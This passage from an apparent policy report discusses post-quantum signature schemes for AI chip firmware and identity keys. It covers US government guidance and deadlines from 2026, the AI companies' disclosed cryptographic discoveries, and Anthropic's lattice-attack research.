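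Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more values and might let a forger assemble a third. LMS therefore joins many of these one-time keys in a tree, hashing their public halves in pairs until a single value remains, which is the public key. A tree with ten levels allows 1,024 signatures, enough for a manufacturer to sign a release every week for more than 19 years. The manufacturer must keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used, and NIST, the US standards institute, requires it to make the signatures inside dedicated hardware.

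LMS suits a manufacturer that signs a few releases in a secure room much better than a chip that signs attestation reports. The chip would have to keep a record of which one-time keys it had used through every reset and power failure, and an attacker who restored an old counter could make it use a key twice. The NSA allows LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware, so a device identity key in a national security system would have to use ML-DSA-87.

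Approval also takes longer for identity keys. According to the guide, a product that only checks signatures needs its algorithms tested, but one that makes signatures needs its whole cryptographic module validated, which takes 12 to 18 months.

From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must support CNSA 2.0 unless the purchase documents contain an exception. On 1 October 2026, the NSA (2026) announced further work to help these systems switch. These rules don't cover most commercial AI data centres, so the NSA influences their chips mainly through what manufacturers build for government customers.

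### The June 2026 order and memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. It commits federal agencies to post-quantum standards and cites the risk that adversaries are collecting information now to decrypt later.

Two days later, the director of the Office of Management and Budget set out the schedule in memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). By 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys. Digital signatures on those systems follow in 2031, and lower-priority systems have until 2035. That last deadline differs from the account in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), which reported that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition to 2030. The memorandum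 does not apply to national security systems.

Encryption probably comes first because adversaries may already be collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An attacker who forges a signature in 2035 cannot use it to break into a computer in 2026, but could use it to support a backdated attestation report.

In a technical appendix, Vought writes that device attestation "must be migrated to PQC [post-quantum cryptography] algorithms to prevent device spoofing". No other US guidance comes closer to treating identity keys separately. Attestation has no date of its own, so it presumably follows the schedule for signatures in general. Firmware signatures have no earlier date either.

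Agencies must also find systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography and prioritize replacing or retiring them. An agency might therefore have to replace GPUs whose signatures cannot be changed. The appendix advises against protocols based on symmetric keys but gives no reason. This advice would count against replacing a chip's identity signature with a shared-secret code.

### The NSA advisory of 2 December 2026

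On 2 December, the NSA urged operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up the move to quantum-resistant algorithms. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, whose algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime", according to The Block. It warned that buyers who neglect this when choosing equipment may have to replace the hardware later. Infosecurity Magazine lists quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust among the immediate priorities, along with plans to replace equipment already in use.

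A hardware root of trust is the part of a device that its other protections depend on. The term can cover the identity key as well as the code that checks firmware. The NSA's reason applies to both, because the H100's identity key is stored in permanent fuses.

iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes six steps in the accompanying guidance, including creating post-quantum roots of trust, issuing new certificates and re-signing software and firmware. The NSA says new certificates and signatures improve identity checks and software distribution at the same time. It does not rank device identity above or below firmware.

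Operators who cannot upgrade yet may be able to use larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA-3072, as a stopgap, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already use RSA-3072 for one firmware check. It protects better than RSA-2048 against improved attacks by ordinary computers, but it would not stop a quantum attack.

| Guidance | Where it applies | Firmware signatures | Device identity keys |
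|---|---|---|---|
| CNSA 2.0 | National security systems | Default from 2025, compulsory from 2030 | No separate category; large certificate systems have 2030 and 2033 |
| M-26-15 | Other federal systems | 2031 for priority systems, 2035 for the rest | Same dates; attestation must change to prevent spoofing |
| NSA advisory, December 2026 | National security systems and their suppliers | An immediate priority | No separate priority, though hardware roots of trust may include them |

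The UK's schedule is less specific. The National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish migrating by 2035. After the NSA's warning, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most others.

### What the AI companies disclosed

The NSA also signed a joint statement on 2 December with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies wrote that American "SI" companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", as Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) explains. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate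 and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The agencies did not name the companies, the affected algorithms or the discoveries. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether an attack would need a quantum computer, what key size it could break, or whether it would affect signatures at all. According to The Paypers, the statement also contains no timetable or technical requirements, though it brings chip designers and manufacturers into the government's effort to upgrade cryptography.

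The NSA used stronger language in its release that day, calling the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". Both statements can be true, because a discovery might endanger a few valuable keys without threatening most users.

Some reports linked the warning to research on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. But a US official said the NSA was referring to a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not identify the companies that had disclosed it.

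Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement supporting the government's advice. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed he had been briefed. He called the matter "a big deal" but said he could not yet give all the details.

### Speculation about ordinary computers

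Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave a little more detail in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. Its engineers had not been told what the discoveries were, but they understood that there had been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. They assumed that a well-resourced state might now be able to break that system.

Mozilla is considering how to move away from 256-bit curves and RSA-2048, but it does not believe that P-384 or RSA-4096 is at immediate risk. These precautions would make sense for an attack on either elliptic curves or RSA, so it is unclear from them which system Mozilla has in mind. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, also guessed that the discovery might be a faster way either to factor numbers or to solve the discrete logarithm problem that elliptic curves depend on.

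Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer could break both P-384 identity keys and RSA-3072 firmware keys, but ordinary computers have no single method that breaks both. An attack on elliptic curves from an ordinary computer could therefore expose the identity keys and leave the firmware keys intact, and a new factoring method might do the reverse.

The best general attack on an $n$-bit curve takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps on an ordinary computer, or $2^{192}$ for P-384. Cryptographers usually put RSA-3072 at around $2^{128}$, so the $2^{n/3}$ attack that Justin Drake suggested would only bring P-384 down to the level of RSA-3072. A $2^{n/5}$ attack would be much more dangerous. It would take about $2^{77}$ steps for P-384, which may be within a state's reach, and only $2^{51}$ for a 256-bit curve.

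Such an attack would let someone forge chip identities before anyone had built a large quantum computer, so manufacturers could not rely on forecasts of quantum computing to decide when to replace the keys. But neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed that anyone has found such an attack.

### Anthropic's lattice research

ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the scheme more efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this algebraic structure.

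At very large sizes, the algorithm would be faster than any earlier method. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial if the lattices grow in a certain way. For example, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 squares the work of an attack that takes $2^n$ steps, but raises the work of a quasi-polynomial attack that takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ steps only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. Larger keys would then add much less security than their designers expected.

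The real attack is far too slow to be practical at the sizes people use. Root.cz reports an initial assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not break the smallest version of ML-DSA. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical attack and could not. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) notes that RSA is unaffected.

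The finding still weakens the case for relying on structured lattices alone. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in them, though more in lattices without the extra structure. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* leaves open whether those improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break. The group wants NIST to standardise more varied schemes but also recommends continuing the post-quantum transition. Waiting would leave people dependent on RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

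### ML-DSA or hash-based signatures

For firmware, the research strengthens the case for the NSA's existing preference for LMS and XMSS. Their security does not depend on lattices, as ML-DSA's does, and a chip that stores its signature check in read-only memory cannot switch if ML-DSA later fails. It makes sense to use the most conservative scheme for firmware signatures because they also protect the updates a manufacturer might use to replace a weakened identity algorithm.

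Identity keys have fewer options. NIST has standardised SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that does not require the signer to track used keys, so a chip could use it for attestation. Vought's memorandum describes it as a robust fallback that does not depend on lattices, and Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends it for the same reason. But the NSA excludes it from national security systems. In March 2026, an NSA official expected no major changes to the CNSA 2.0 list (Stern, 2026), and the December guidance kept ML-DSA-87.

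The smallest signature from a "fast" version of SLH-DSA is about 17 kilobytes, compared with less than 5 for ML-DSA-87, but a daily report could easily carry that much data. Slow signing would matter more for location checks that time a signed reply, because each extra 10 milliseconds allows the responder to be up to 1,000 kilometres farther away. The chip could instead answer the timed request at once and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

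A chip could also sign each report with two schemes, and the verifier could require both signatures. The review group recommends pairing schemes with different mathematical foundations. Pairing ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature would protect against an attack that breaks ML-DSA on an ordinary computer, but not against a quantum attack on lattices, since a quantum computer that could run that attack could presumably break the elliptic-curve key too. Pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would protect against both kinds of attack.

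### The case for replacing identity keys first

The NSA orders its deadlines largely by how hard each signature is to change. A regulator that mainly needs to count chips or check where they are might reasonably use a different order, because both tasks fail if an attacker can forge a chip's identity and neither depends on controlling the chip's code.

On a chip with a reliable DICE engine, attestation can detect both impostors and forged firmware, while secure boot cannot detect impostors. On such a chip, a broken identity key therefore harms a verifier more than a broken firmware key does.

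Quantum computers will probably break P-384 before RSA-3072, and a non-quantum attack on elliptic curves might break it even earlier. Yet CNSA 2.0 gives large certificate systems three years longer than firmware signing to switch exclusively to post-quantum algorithms. If attackers can forge chip identities before that deadline, a verifier will no longer be able to make a trustworthy enrolment list from certificates alone.

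Part of the identity system is also easier to repair on chips already in service. For the H100, new upper certificates and an enrolment list would stop phantom chips without any change to the hardware, but they would not stop impersonation.

The main argument against replacing identity signatures first is that firmware often protects the identity key. On a chip without DICE or similar protection, forged firmware could use that key to sign a false report, even if the signature is post-quantum. Firmware signatures must also come first where firmware enforces a computing cap or a licence.

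For chips already in service, a verifier should start with certificates and enrolment lists, which do not require new hardware. Before chips still in design go into production, the manufacturer has to include both a post-quantum firmware check and a way to make post-quantum identity signatures.
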